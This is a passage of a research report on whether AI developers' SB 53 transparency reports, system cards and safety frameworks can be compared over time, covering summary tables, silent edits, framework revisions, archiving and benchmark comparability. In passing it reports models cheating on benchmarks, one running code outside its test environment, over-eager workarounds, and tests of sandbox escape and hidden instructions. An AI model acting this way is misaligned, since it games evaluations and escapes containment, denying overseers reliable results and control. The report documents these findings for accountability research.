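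*ES-Trace* (2026), a study of what developers of code-generating models disclose about ethical sourcing, suggests that model cards alone can give an incomplete record of changes in disclosure. It compared successive releases with and without the documents their cards refer to. Comparing the cards alone missed 19 of 40 changes, of which 13 were improvements and 6 were regressions. For example, none of the four cards for the open OLMo models had evidence about emissions. The linked technical reports had it for OLMo 1 and 2 but not for OLMo 3 and 3.1, so a reader of the cards alone would have seen no change. The study covers a different kind of disclosure, but the same error is easy to make wherever a card points to a longer report.

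Even the correct document may report results under a different framework from the one SB 53 covers. The law's risk summaries concern assessments under a developer's frontier AI framework, but Anthropic's hub summarises "RSP Evaluations", named after its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI rates the models "High" in cybersecurity under its older Preparedness Framework, while its Frontier Governance Framework uses three numbered tiers. OpenAI acknowledges that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. The companies probably use many of the same tests under both kinds of framework, but a reader cannot assume that "High" corresponds to a particular numbered tier.

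A report and a framework can depend closely on each other, as a dispute in February showed. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes the allegation and says a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in the Preparedness Framework.

SB 53 does not appear by name on the hub or in the recent titles on OpenAI's and Google's lists. Anthropic and OpenAI do name the law in their frameworks, but readers have to infer its connection to the documents for individual models.

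### Anthropic's summary tables

Anthropic's hub is the closest any of these companies has come to publishing a standard form. It is a favourable case, since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with "industry-leading transparency". By October the hub had 19 tables, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) to Claude Haiku 5.5.

Most of Anthropic's tables up to Opus 5 in July 2026 have the same twelve headings. Eight cover the model's description, benchmarked capabilities, acceptable uses, release date, modalities, architecture and training, training data, and testing. The other four are access surfaces (the products and cloud services that offer the model), guidance for software developers, the knowledge cutoff date, and the software and hardware used in development. Anthropic dropped these four starting in September 2026 and added no new headings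 over the whole period.

SB 53 requires none of the four, but losing the knowledge cutoff matters because it helps researchers judge whether a test's answers might have been in a model's training data. Three tables from before September were already shorter. Those for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 omit software and hardware, for example, and the one for Mythos Preview omits the knowledge cutoff.

The contents under a heading can vary even when the heading stays the same. "Benchmarked Capabilities" contains no scores, only a pointer to an announcement, a web page or a section of the system card. "Modalities" includes audio output through text-to-speech for Sonnet 5 in June but not for Opus 5 in July. The June tables also list audio output for Fable 5 but only text for Mythos 5, although Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with added safeguards. The field therefore seems to describe the product around the model as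 well as the model. A researcher who plotted it over time would see Claude lose audio output in mid-2026, though Anthropic may only have changed how it described its apps.

The tests vary much more. Each table summarises a few from the full system card:

| Model | Tests summarised, apart from catastrophic risk | "RSP Evaluations" section |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Harder safety prompts, alignment | Yes |
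| Sonnet 4.6 | Ambiguous requests, over-eager computer use | Yes, brief |
| Mythos Preview | Finding software flaws | No |
| Opus 4.7 | Long conversations, destructive actions | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | Political even-handedness, hidden instructions, honesty about code | No |
| Fable 5 | Attacks on its cyber safeguards | No |
| Mythos 5 | Harmful requests, influence campaigns | No |
| Sonnet 5 | User wellbeing, elections, alignment | Yes |
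| Opus 5 | User wellbeing, hidden instructions, alignment | Yes |
| Fable 5.1 | Self-harm, hidden instructions, alignment | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | Writing exploits, protein design | No |
| Opus 5.5 | Disordered eating, escape from a sandbox | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Political even-handedness, honesty | Yes |
| Haiku 5.5 | Elections, safety of agents | Yes |

No test appears for all fourteen models. Tests of political even-handedness appear for two, as do tests on elections. Anthropic may have had good reasons for its choices. Haiku 5.5, for example, came out a month before the US midterm elections, when readers would have wanted to know how it handled questions about voting. The summaries also do not appear to be limited to good news. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.6 was substantially more prone than earlier models to over-eager workarounds. But when a test is missing from a table, a researcher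 cannot tell from the table whether Anthropic ran it.

The gaps in the last column matter more for SB 53. The gap for Mythos 5.1 matters little, because its evaluations appear in the table for Fable 5.1, which is the same model. For Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, however, Anthropic gives the formal result in one sentence, stating that it deployed the model "under CB-1 capabilities and autonomy threat model 1". CB-1 is Anthropic's threshold for significantly helping someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons.

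The "RSP Evaluations" sections also stopped covering cyberattacks after Opus 4.6. This is consistent with the Responsible Scaling Policy, which had no formal threshold for cyber capabilities. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks, and Anthropic covers them in its Frontier Compliance Framework. Some later tables include cyber tests outside those sections. A researcher would have to use the system cards for a consistent account of cyber risk.

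The hub also has copying errors that could produce wrong data when software extracts the text. Under the heading "Agentic Coding", the Fable 5.1 table repeats a paragraph about Mythos 5 that originally described a test of influence campaigns. The Sonnet 5 table attributes its summaries to the "Claude 4.8 system card".

### The statutory list, field by field

Three of Anthropic's tables, from February, June and September, show how well a summary of this kind matches the eleven items in the Act.

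| Required item | Opus 4.6 | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | Hosts the table | Hosts the table | Hosts the table |
| Means of communication | Not in table | Not in table | Not in table |
| Release date | Month and year | Month and year | Month and year |
| Languages | Not in table | Not in table | Not in table |
| Output modalities | Text, diagrams, audio | Text | Text, diagrams |
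| Intended uses | Knowledge work, coding, agents | Defensive cybersecurity and biology | Everyday tasks, fixing bugs, office documents |
| Restrictions | Link to usage policy | Link to usage policy, selected partners only | Link to usage policy |
| Risk assessments | Weapons, AI research, cyber | No separate section | Alignment, AI research, chemical and biological weapons |
| Results | Below the next thresholds; precautions for AI research | Treated as CB-1 | Treated as CB-1, below higher thresholds |
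| Third-party involvement | Unnamed biodefence experts and cyber partners | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Other steps under the framework | New cyber safeguards, sabotage risk report promised | Limited access | Automated filters for weapons requests |

A system card or another page of Anthropic's website could easily supply the two missing basic items. No table is a complete transparency report by itself. The table for Mythos 5 is the closest to a bare notice of release, even though Anthropic described the model as exceptional in software engineering and scientific research.

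OpenAI and Google put similar information in different places. The introduction to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card describes what the model is for and mentions that nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback before release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) has separate fields for description and inputs, and one called "Model dependencies", which names Gemini 3.5 Flash as the model's base. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) traces that model back to Gemini 3 Flash. Researchers can use this information to reconstruct which model came from which, though SB 53 does not require it and Anthropic's tables have no equivalent field.

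Formats also differ within a company. The GPT-5.5 Instant card covers safety, robustness and health in its first seven pages, while the GPT-5.5 card has a chapter on safeguards that begins on page 38, with separate headings for monitoring, enforcement and trusted access. Some elements carry over. OpenAI piloted a check based on representative user conversations in its GPT-5.4 Thinking card, and the GPT-5.5 card includes estimates of the same kind, based on conversations with a newer model.

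Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found similar variety just before SB 53 took effect. The documents they reviewed for Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 differed greatly in scope, depth and structure. Google had a section on sustainability, for instance, while xAI concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack. In 100 other model cards from Hugging Face, they counted 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. Most of those cards come from outside the frontier companies, so the count overstates the problem for SB 53 reports.

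The same study gave several frontier developers scores of about 80% for completeness, using three language models that voted on whether each item was present. Reports can score highly without sharing a format. For example, two companies can both describe their cyber testing in detail but give no information that a reader can compare directly.

### Extending the series before 2026

Researchers can use voluntary system cards to start the record before January 2026, though how far back they can go varies by company. Anthropic's hub goes back to February 2025. Its table for Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has the same twelve headings as its table for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, so the format did not visibly change when SB 53 took effect. Anthropic shortened the tables eight months after the law took effect. Opus 4.1, released in 2025, has no table of its own, only a pointer to an addendum.

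OpenAI's series can begin with the 2023 GPT-4 system card, but it is incomplete. Fortune (2025) reported that the company released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. Fortune also reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, which led 60 UK lawmakers to accuse it of breaking an international commitment. Google later published a six-page card, which Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called "meager", according to the same article. Google's cards became fuller with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), which the company says contains more essential information than earlier cards, so November 2025 is a safer starting point for Google.

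xAI's early record is thinner. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, found no system card for that model in July 2025, although xAI had published documentation for Grok 4.1 by the end of the year.

The early cards varied just as widely in how much evidence about risk they included. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what seven companies had disclosed by July 2025. On biological and chemical risks, Anthropic reported more than ten evaluations of Claude Opus 4 over 16 pages, Google gave moderate detail for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and DeepSeek reported nothing for R1.

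Public documents may also understate what a company would disclose if asked standard questions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored some developers on reports they had prepared themselves and others, including Anthropic and xAI, on reports compiled by the index's own team. The second group scored about half as high. Companies willing to fill in a questionnaire may already be more open, which could explain part of the difference.

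Researchers can therefore use the older cards as a baseline for a single company, as long as they treat gaps from before January 2026 differently from later ones. Before then, a company could skip a report without breaking SB 53, and the companies that published may have had the most to show. An average across companies for 2025 would mostly reflect which ones chose to publish.

### When ownership changes

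A company's reports can also change when it changes owners, because the $500 million test includes affiliates' revenue in the prior calendar year, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). If an independent laboratory with $80 million in revenue trains a frontier model, its transparency report needs only the seven basic items. If a company with $5 billion in revenue then buys the laboratory, their combined revenue exceeds the threshold, and the next report must also include the four risk summaries.

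If the purchase takes place in June, the wording leaves it unclear whether the larger duties begin at once or the following January. The buyer had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, but the two companies were not yet affiliates. Conversely, an AI laboratory sold by a large company might lose those duties and stop publishing risk summaries. A reader unaware of the sale could mistake this for a decision to become more secretive.

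## Do published reports stay available and unchanged?

A researcher building a series needs both the original and current versions of each report. Developers often edit reports to correct mistakes, so the current version usually has more accurate results. But without the original, the researcher could credit a company with disclosing something on release day that it added a month later.

SB 53 does little to preserve either text, since it requires developers to justify changes only to their frameworks and to keep originals only of information they redact. According to AGORA's copy of the Act, a developer that learns more about a safety incident "may file an amended report" with the state, but the Act has no such provision for transparency reports. Its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk does give developers a reason to correct errors quickly.

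### Edits to Anthropic's documents

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 came out on 30 June with no changelog. The next day, The Decoder updated its article *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap to Opus model series* (2026) because Anthropic had sent it a corrected result for BrowseComp, a test of how well a model finds obscure information on the web. A changelog later added to the card dates its BrowseComp update to 10 July. A researcher who copied the score from the card in early July may therefore have recorded a number that Anthropic had already corrected for The Decoder.

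In *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026), ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company documents, records this edit by comparing copies saved on 8 and 14 July. It counts 251 modified sentences but attributes most to spacing, punctuation and page breaks, and reports no apparent change to the safety findings. The number of modified sentences is therefore a poor measure of how much a card has changed.

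Other Anthropic documents from 2026 also have changelogs, including the *System Cards* for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview and the joint one for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. So does the amended version of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a longer analysis of whether Mythos Preview might act against its developer's intentions. The table separates changes to findings from smaller fixes.

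| Document | Published | Edited | Results and risk statements | Descriptions and attributions | Typography and layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 card | 17 February | 6 March | Lowered two BrowseComp scores | None listed | Moved a misplaced section |
| Mythos Preview card | 7 April | 8 April | Corrected findings from an outside evaluator, Eleos AI Research | Removed a quotation that came from a different model | Fixed two model names |
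| Mythos Preview risk update | 7 April | 10 April | None listed | Clarified which risks and which tests it meant | Added page numbers |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card | 9 June | 11 and 25 June | Changed alignment risk in the summary from "low" to "very low" | Rewrote the account of one set of safeguards | Switched to American spelling |
| Sonnet 5 card | 30 June | 10 July | Updated the BrowseComp section | None listed | Adjusted spacing and punctuation |

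The Sonnet 4.6 entry sets a good example for reporting a changed result because it gives the old score, the new score and the reason. Anthropic had improved its method for detecting cheating and found more cases in which the model had reached an answer in an unintended way. The best score for a single agent fell from 74.72% to 74.01%, and the score for several agents working together fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. Anthropic corrected the two scores differently. For the single agent, it marked nine suspect answers wrong without rerunning those questions. For the group, it removed the leaked answers and reran eleven questions, and the agents still got five right. It rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent setup, so scores for other setups still depend on the older detection method.

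The change from "low" to "very low" in the executive summary of the Fable 5 card corrected an inconsistency. An earlier copy of the card (Anthropic, 2026), hosted on a personal website, has "low" in the summary and "very low" in the detailed section on the same risk. A dataset that took its values from the summary in mid-June and again in July would show the risk falling, even though Anthropic's assessment had not changed.

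On 11 June, two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic began sending requests for help developing frontier language models to an older Opus model. It updated the descriptions throughout the model's card the same day, and the card now describes the original safeguard only in passages about the model's own welfare. The current card is therefore more useful to customers than the first version, but less reliable as a description of what Anthropic released on 9 June.

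Clarifications can matter as much as changed scores. In April, Anthropic edited the risk update to explain that it had red-teamed (deliberately tried to defeat) only one key component of a monitoring system. No result changed, but readers of the first version could have thought the testing covered more than it did.

All these examples come from Anthropic, and they are easy to find because it dates and lists its edits. Counting changelog entries would make a company that records its edits look more careless than one that edits its cards without a record. OpenAI publishes some later information in separate addenda and updates, which leaves the original card unchanged unless the company also edits it. Readers can't tell from the single date on Google's list of model cards whether the text is the original. The more systematic evidence on OpenAI, Google and xAI is about their safety frameworks.

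### How much companies disclose when they revise a framework

Zhu measured how often developers identify the changes they made to their safety frameworks when they describe a revision. The study excludes system cards, so it doesn't measure changes in the reports. Changes to the frameworks still matter here because companies use the frameworks to judge their models, and the risk findings in the reports depend on them.

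Zhu collected the frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. For the seven developers with at least two labelled versions, Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, meaning statements that bind a company to a practice at any strength from "must" to "may". A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, responsible party, strength or consequence, or the amount of information the company would disclose. For example, replacing "will" with "may" is material, but renumbering a section is not.

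For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone reading only the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. A vague mention counts as disclosure under the lenient definition but not under the strict one.

| What the company's account does | Changes | Strict definition | Lenient definition | Example |
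|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the change and its direction | 140 | Disclosed | Disclosed | Meta listed a change for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Mentions the subject only | 134 | Undisclosed | Disclosed | Microsoft moved from reviewing its framework every six months to at least every twelve, and described this as "adjusting the update cadence" |
| Does not mention it | 118 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | OpenAI weakened a commitment to outside research and government access, and none of its twelve changelog items mentioned it |

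The strict rate of undisclosed change is (118 + 134) / 392, or 64%, and the lenient rate is 118 / 392, or 30%. These rates cover eight of the twelve pairs, because xAI published no account of its four revisions. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as undisclosed would raise the strict rate to 71%. The figures also leave out five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, and including those would lower the rate. Zhu checked one of the five in full and found that the redline marked all five material changes, though Anthropic's written summaries alone would have left two undisclosed under the strict definition.

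Longer explanations were not always more complete. Anthropic explained version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in more than 14,000 words but left 67% of material changes undisclosed on the strict definition. Google DeepMind explained its April 2026 revision in 358 words, divided into six items, and left 48% undisclosed, the lowest share among the eight revisions. Explanations with more separate items tended to cover more of the changes, but eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern.

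Zhu also found that 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments, or 75%, weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document or a non-binding section. This count excludes 173 new commitments. Including them as changes lowers the share to about 48%. Companies loosened existing promises much more often than they tightened them, but the frameworks did not necessarily become weaker overall.

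Under the strict definition, companies left 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings undisclosed. Under the lenient definition, the gap nearly disappears, at 33% and 30%. So companies were about equally likely to omit either kind of change altogether, but they described weakenings more vaguely. Under the strict definition, weakenings were undisclosed more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight pairs, although some pairs had very few strengthenings (OpenAI's had two). Zhu's significance test treats each change as independent, which overstates the certainty when dozens of changes come from one revision and one changelog.

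The study's main weakness is its coding. A Claude model, made by one of the companies under study, did the first pass, and other runs and versions of Claude did the reliability checks. Zhu wrote the rules and settled disagreements, but no other person coded the changes independently. In a test on a small sample, two Claude models agreed with Zhu's disclosure codes at 0.59 and 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

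Most of these disagreements were about whether a mention was clear or vague. An earlier round of coding gave a strict rate of 67% and a lenient rate of 53%. After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate barely moved, but the lenient rate fell to 30%. The finding that companies fail to identify most changes clearly is therefore much more reliable than the estimate of how many they omit completely. A researcher who wants to know whether a threshold changed between two reports should compare the framework texts directly.

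### Withdrawn and silently replaced versions

The changelog of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework describes four versions. By the time Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had withdrawn the first three (December 2025, March 2026 and June 2026) from the portal that hosts the framework. Readers can see Anthropic's description of what it changed but cannot check it against the earlier texts.

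On 8 June, Anthropic revised its compliance framework's threshold for help with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The next day it published the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, which concluded that the model fell short of that threshold but called this a "much less clear judgment than for previous models". Readers can still consult the Responsible Scaling Policy from that period, which has a threshold for the same danger, but they cannot tell from the compliance framework whether the June revision made its threshold harder to reach.

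Companies also replace files without changing the version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, and most were harmless. OpenAI fixed punctuation in its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname. But Meta made two material changes to its Frontier AI Framework in March 2025 while still calling it version 1.1, so a citation to that version could refer to different rules. One change narrowed the framework's scope from models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones to models that exceed them. The other changed what would trigger a decision not to release a model.

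Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June after a US government export-control directive, but their system card stayed online, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*. Bike4Mind, a software vendor, nevertheless kept its own copy of the 319-page file.

### Archiving with dated copies and hashes

A researcher can avoid depending on developers by saving each report on the day it appears and checking regularly for changes. The researcher should save the original file and record its web address and the date and time of the download. Saving the address alone is not enough. Anthropic's landing page for the Fable 5 card redirects to a separate PDF, so the same link can lead to a new version after an edit. The first and amended editions of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) have different addresses, so someone who saved only the first could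 miss the correction.

A hash lets a researcher check whether two copies of a file are the same. Zhu used SHA-256, a standard formula that turns any file into a string of 64 characters. Identical files always produce the same string, and changing a comma will in practice produce a different one. If a researcher hashes a card on release day and again a month later, a different result shows that the company has replaced the file. The hashes don't show what changed or whether the change matters, since re-exporting an unaltered document can also change the hash. To find out, the researcher has to compare the two texts and sort the differences, as in the table of Anthropic's edits.

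A hash also cannot prove who published a file or when. A dated copy held by an independent body is better evidence, especially if the developer later disputes what it published. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library that stores copies of web pages, supplied fourteen of the files in Zhu's collection. Researchers can ask it to save a report on release day and can publish their own list of hashes at the same time, so others can later confirm that nobody has altered the saved files.

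Automated trackers are useful for noticing edits but less reliable for interpreting them. On ConductAtlas's page for the Sonnet 5 card, a computer-generated summary gives the model's name as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the page lists no changes even though ConductAtlas documented the July edit. ConductAtlas computed its hash from text extracted from the PDF but did not record the version of its extraction software, so other people may be unable to reproduce the hash. The site also doesn't offer a text comparison of its two saved PDFs, so readers can check its count of 251 modified sentences only if they have both original files.

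## Can stated capabilities be compared across model versions?

SB 53 does not require general capability scores, but developers often include them in their system cards. Most of these scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Anthropic's hub summarises different tests for different models, as the tables above showed, but its full system cards repeat many of the same benchmarks. Readers can usually compare models within one card, but comparing scores from different cards is much riskier because Anthropic has often changed the test, the settings or the grader between cards.

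### Which tests recur in Anthropic's cards

The table follows a single model through three cards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so large differences within a row come mainly from the tests. The June scores are from R&D World (2026), a trade publication that compiled them from Anthropic's card. The other scores are from Anthropic's July card for Opus 5 and its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

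| Type of task | Card of 9 June | Card of 24 July | Card of 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software | SWE-bench Pro: 80.0% | SWE-bench Pro: 80% | SWE-bench Pro: 80% |
| Fixing software, easier set | SWE-bench Verified: 95.0% | Score for Opus 5 only | Not in card |
| Working from a command line | Terminal-Bench 2.1: 84.3% | FrontierBench 0.1: 33.8% | Terminal-Bench 4.0: 42% |
| Operating a computer by mouse and keyboard | OSWorld-Verified: 85.0% | OSWorld 2.0: 66.1% | OSWorld 2.0, August tasks: 72.9% |
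| Expert questions, no tools | Humanity's Last Exam: 59.0% (Mythos 5) | Humanity's Last Exam: 56.5% | Humanity's Last Exam: 57.8% |
| Finding obscure facts online | BrowseComp: 88.0% (Mythos 5) | BrowseComp: 87.4% | Not in card |

Only SWE-bench Pro kept the same name and score. The command-line scores fell from 84% to 34% and then rose to 42% because Anthropic used three different tests. FrontierBench is a harder successor to Terminal-Bench 2.1 from the same team, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 covers much the same subjects as FrontierBench. If a researcher recorded the first and last scores as "Terminal-Bench" without the version numbers, the model would seem to have lost half its skill in three months.

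Anthropic drops some tests because it considers them saturated, meaning that the best models score at or near the maximum. It left CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, out of the July card for this reason. Opus 5 scored 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified in July, and the September card omits that test. Anthropic dropped a set of AI research tasks more gradually. In July it reported only the tasks with no maximum score and one other task that models had not yet mastered, because the rest no longer distinguished recent models from one another. In September it didn't run the set.

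Saturation probably doesn't explain every omission. The September card also lacks MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use on which Opus 5 had scored 85.8%, and RiemannBench, a private set of research-level mathematics problems.

Replacing easy tests with harder ones is sensible, but it can hide progress from anyone who averages the scores in each card. If a developer retires each test once models score above 95% and adds new tests on which models first score 30%, the average could stay near 60% for years while the models improve greatly.

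A test's conditions can also change while its name stays the same. For the September run of Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic restricted the tool that opens web pages, after finding that a model could use the unrestricted version to run code outside its test environment. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the original grader for DRACO, a test of research reports, but it became unavailable, so Anthropic uses Claude Opus 4.6 instead. Anthropic notes that, according to DRACO's creators, changing the grader can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the ranking.

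An unchanged test can become easier if a newer model's training data includes the material the test is based on. ArXivMath takes its problems from recent mathematics papers. Anthropic used the June 2026 problems to test both Opus 5, whose knowledge ends in May, and Mythos 5.1, whose knowledge ends in June. Without tools, Opus 5 scored 90.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3%, but Mythos 5.1's training data may have included some of the papers.

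Another setting, reasoning effort, controls how long a model works on a problem. More effort usually helps, but on the main set of FrontierCode, a programming test, Fable 5.1 got its best score (50.9%) at medium effort. At higher settings it made more unrequested changes, which the grader counts as failures. Fable 5 did best at a higher setting, with 53.5%. It therefore scores higher when each model uses its best setting, but Fable 5.1 is slightly ahead when both use low or medium effort.

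Researchers need to know a test's settings to interpret its scores, and Anthropic has sometimes had to correct the settings it published. In the Opus 4.8 card, it changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" for one test (a token is a short piece of text). In the Fable 5 card, it corrected the effort level behind the best Vending-Bench result from maximum to high. In the Opus 4.6 card, it relabelled a test from "OSWorld" to "OSWorld-Verified".

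### OpenAI's models

OpenAI's scores have similar breaks. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, scores rose from 58.6% to 64.6% on SWE-bench Pro and from 84.4% to 90.4% on BrowseComp. These gains are fairly easy to interpret if OpenAI kept the same settings. For computer use, however, the two models have scores on different tests, with GPT-5.5 at 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified and GPT-5.6 Sol at 62.6% on OSWorld 2.0. Anthropic's Fable 5 dropped by even more between the same two tests, so the lower score doesn't mean that OpenAI's newer model is worse.

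The GPT-5.5 scores come from R&D World, and the GPT-5.6 Sol scores come from Anthropic's July card. That card is a convenient source for competitors' scores, but it is incomplete. Anthropic takes most of these scores from the competitors' own publications or from public leaderboards, and a dash in its table means only that Anthropic gives no score.

A model's benchmark score can depend on its harness, the program through which it runs commands and uses tools. Anthropic also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierBench, where the model scored 37.5% with a simple harness called mini-SWE-agent. Harbor ran the same model on the same benchmark with OpenAI's Codex harness and got 34.4%. A researcher who took one company's score from Anthropic and another's from Harbor could mistake this three-point difference for a difference between models.

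### Older models beside the new one

Most usefully, Anthropic's cards often include new results for older models, so researchers can compare models on the new version of a test when it changes. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) gives Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores of 70.6% for Sonnet 5.5 and 10.3% for Sonnet 5, which came out at the end of June, before Anthropic had begun reporting this version of the test. Without the Sonnet 5 score, 70.6% would look like a decline from the scores above 80% that other Claude models got on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

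Anthropic can also re-test models to correct its own mistakes. Before the July release, it found that its software had been truncating long documents in GDP.pdf, a test of how well models read professional files. Fixing the bug raised the scores substantially, so Anthropic re-ran the earlier models and published revised results.

However, a new card sometimes reuses an older model's score from an earlier card. For Toolathlon, a test of office and business tasks, Anthropic copied the older scores from the July card. It had run the older models without safety filters but ran Fable 5.1 with them. Fable 5.1 scored 77.8% and Opus 5 scored 80.6%, a gap of about 9 out of 324 attempts. Anthropic counted four of Fable 5.1's attempts as failures because the filters stopped them, and an older model completed part or all of another eleven. The filters could therefore account for much of the gap.

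The company that sells the models also produces many of the comparisons. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, complains that Anthropic's launch page for Opus 5.5 makes a claim that nobody outside the company can check. This objection is strong for results from private tests but weaker where an outside body publishes scores on the same benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic reported 52.3% for Opus 5 and 42.0% for Fable 5, and the public leaderboard listed 51.8% and 44.5%. Outside organisations also ran some tests of the new models, including the ARC-AGI puzzles and GDPval-AA, a comparison of professional work.

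### The same model in two reports

When a model has different scores on the same test in two cards, the difference is a rough estimate of how much the measurement itself changed. The table compares the July and September cards for three models.

| Test | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 79.2% → 79.2% | 80% → 80% | 64.6% → 64.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 56.3% → 56.6% | 56.5% → 57.8% | No scores |
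| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.7% → 63.6% | 63.9% → 63.8% | No scores |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 26.0% → 26.9% | 17.4% → 17.1% | 18.1% → 19.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 70.6% → 75.4% | 66.1% → 72.9% | 62.6% → no score |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1861 → 1824 | 1747 → 1723 | 1736 → 1711 |
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 1720 → 1685 | 1574 → 1572 | 1505 → 1502 |

The identical SWE-bench scores are weak evidence that the test is stable, because Anthropic may have copied them forward. The scores on Humanity's Last Exam and AutomationBench, which changed by up to 1.5 points, are more informative. These are too few scores to calculate a reliable margin of error, but they suggest that a one-point gain between cards should not count as progress.

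OSWorld 2.0 scores changed much more because the benchmark's creators released new task files in August, and they and Anthropic then fixed further problems. Anthropic retested Opus 5 and Fable 5 and stated that the new scores supersede the July ones. Comparing Fable 5.1's 77.9% in September with Opus 5's 70.6% in July would suggest a gain of 7.3 points, but the gain is only 2.5 points when both models are tested on the August version. The change in the test accounts for about two thirds of the apparent gain.

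Comparing ratings from different editions of a leaderboard can even reverse the order of two models. GDPval-AA uses Elo ratings, which rank models by how often graders prefer their work to that of other models. Fable 5.1's September rating of 1853 is below Opus 5's July rating of 1861 but above Opus 5's September rating of 1824. The same reversal occurs on AA-Briefcase, where Fable 5.1 scored 1694. Elo ratings are relative, so adding new models can change the ratings of older ones, and only ratings from the same edition of the leaderboard are comparable.

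Independent indexes have this problem too. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 61 on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a testing company. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* gives the newer Opus 5.5 a score of 58 but ranks it first. The company revises the index and its tests, and now uses GDPval-AA v2.1 and AA-Briefcase v1.1, so even the September ratings in Anthropic's card may not match the current leaderboard.

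### Anthropic's capability index

An index that combines many test results into one score can track models even when individual tests change. Anthropic adapted its index from Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index. An online explainer, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describes how Epoch's index uses item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to compare students who answered different questions. The method estimates the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties together, and it doesn't need every model to take every test.

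In a standard form of the method, each model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a slope a. The slope measures how sharply the test separates stronger models from weaker ones. The expected score is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

If a model's capability (C) equals a test's difficulty (D), the expected score is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as capability increases. A computer then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. Anthropic sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, a capability score of 130.

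Each time Anthropic updates the index, it adds new results and recalculates the scores of older models. The table shows how the published scores have changed. The April score comes from Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, and the last column from Anthropic's hub.

| Model | April | 24 July | 1 September | 2 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 159.2 | | | |
| Mythos 5 | | 161.3 | 159.46 | |
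| Opus 5 | | 162.1 | 160.73 | |
| Mythos 5.1 | | | 161.98 | |
| Sonnet 5.5 | | | | 167.93 |
| Opus 5.5 | | | | 169.12 |

Between July and September, Opus 5's score fell by about 1.4 points and Mythos 5's by 1.8, although neither model had changed. The number of tests behind Opus 5's score rose from 40 to 64 in that time. As with the Elo ratings, comparing scores from different updates can reverse the order of two models. Mythos 5.1's September score is slightly below Opus 5's July score, but Mythos 5.1 is 1.25 points ahead of Opus 5 when both scores come from September.

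Anthropic correctly describes these revisions as well within its margins of error. That is not very reassuring, because most differences between successive models are also small compared with those margins. The margins are wide because Anthropic calculates them by repeating the estimate 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the tests. For Mythos 5.1, the 95% interval runs from 158.2 to 169.0.

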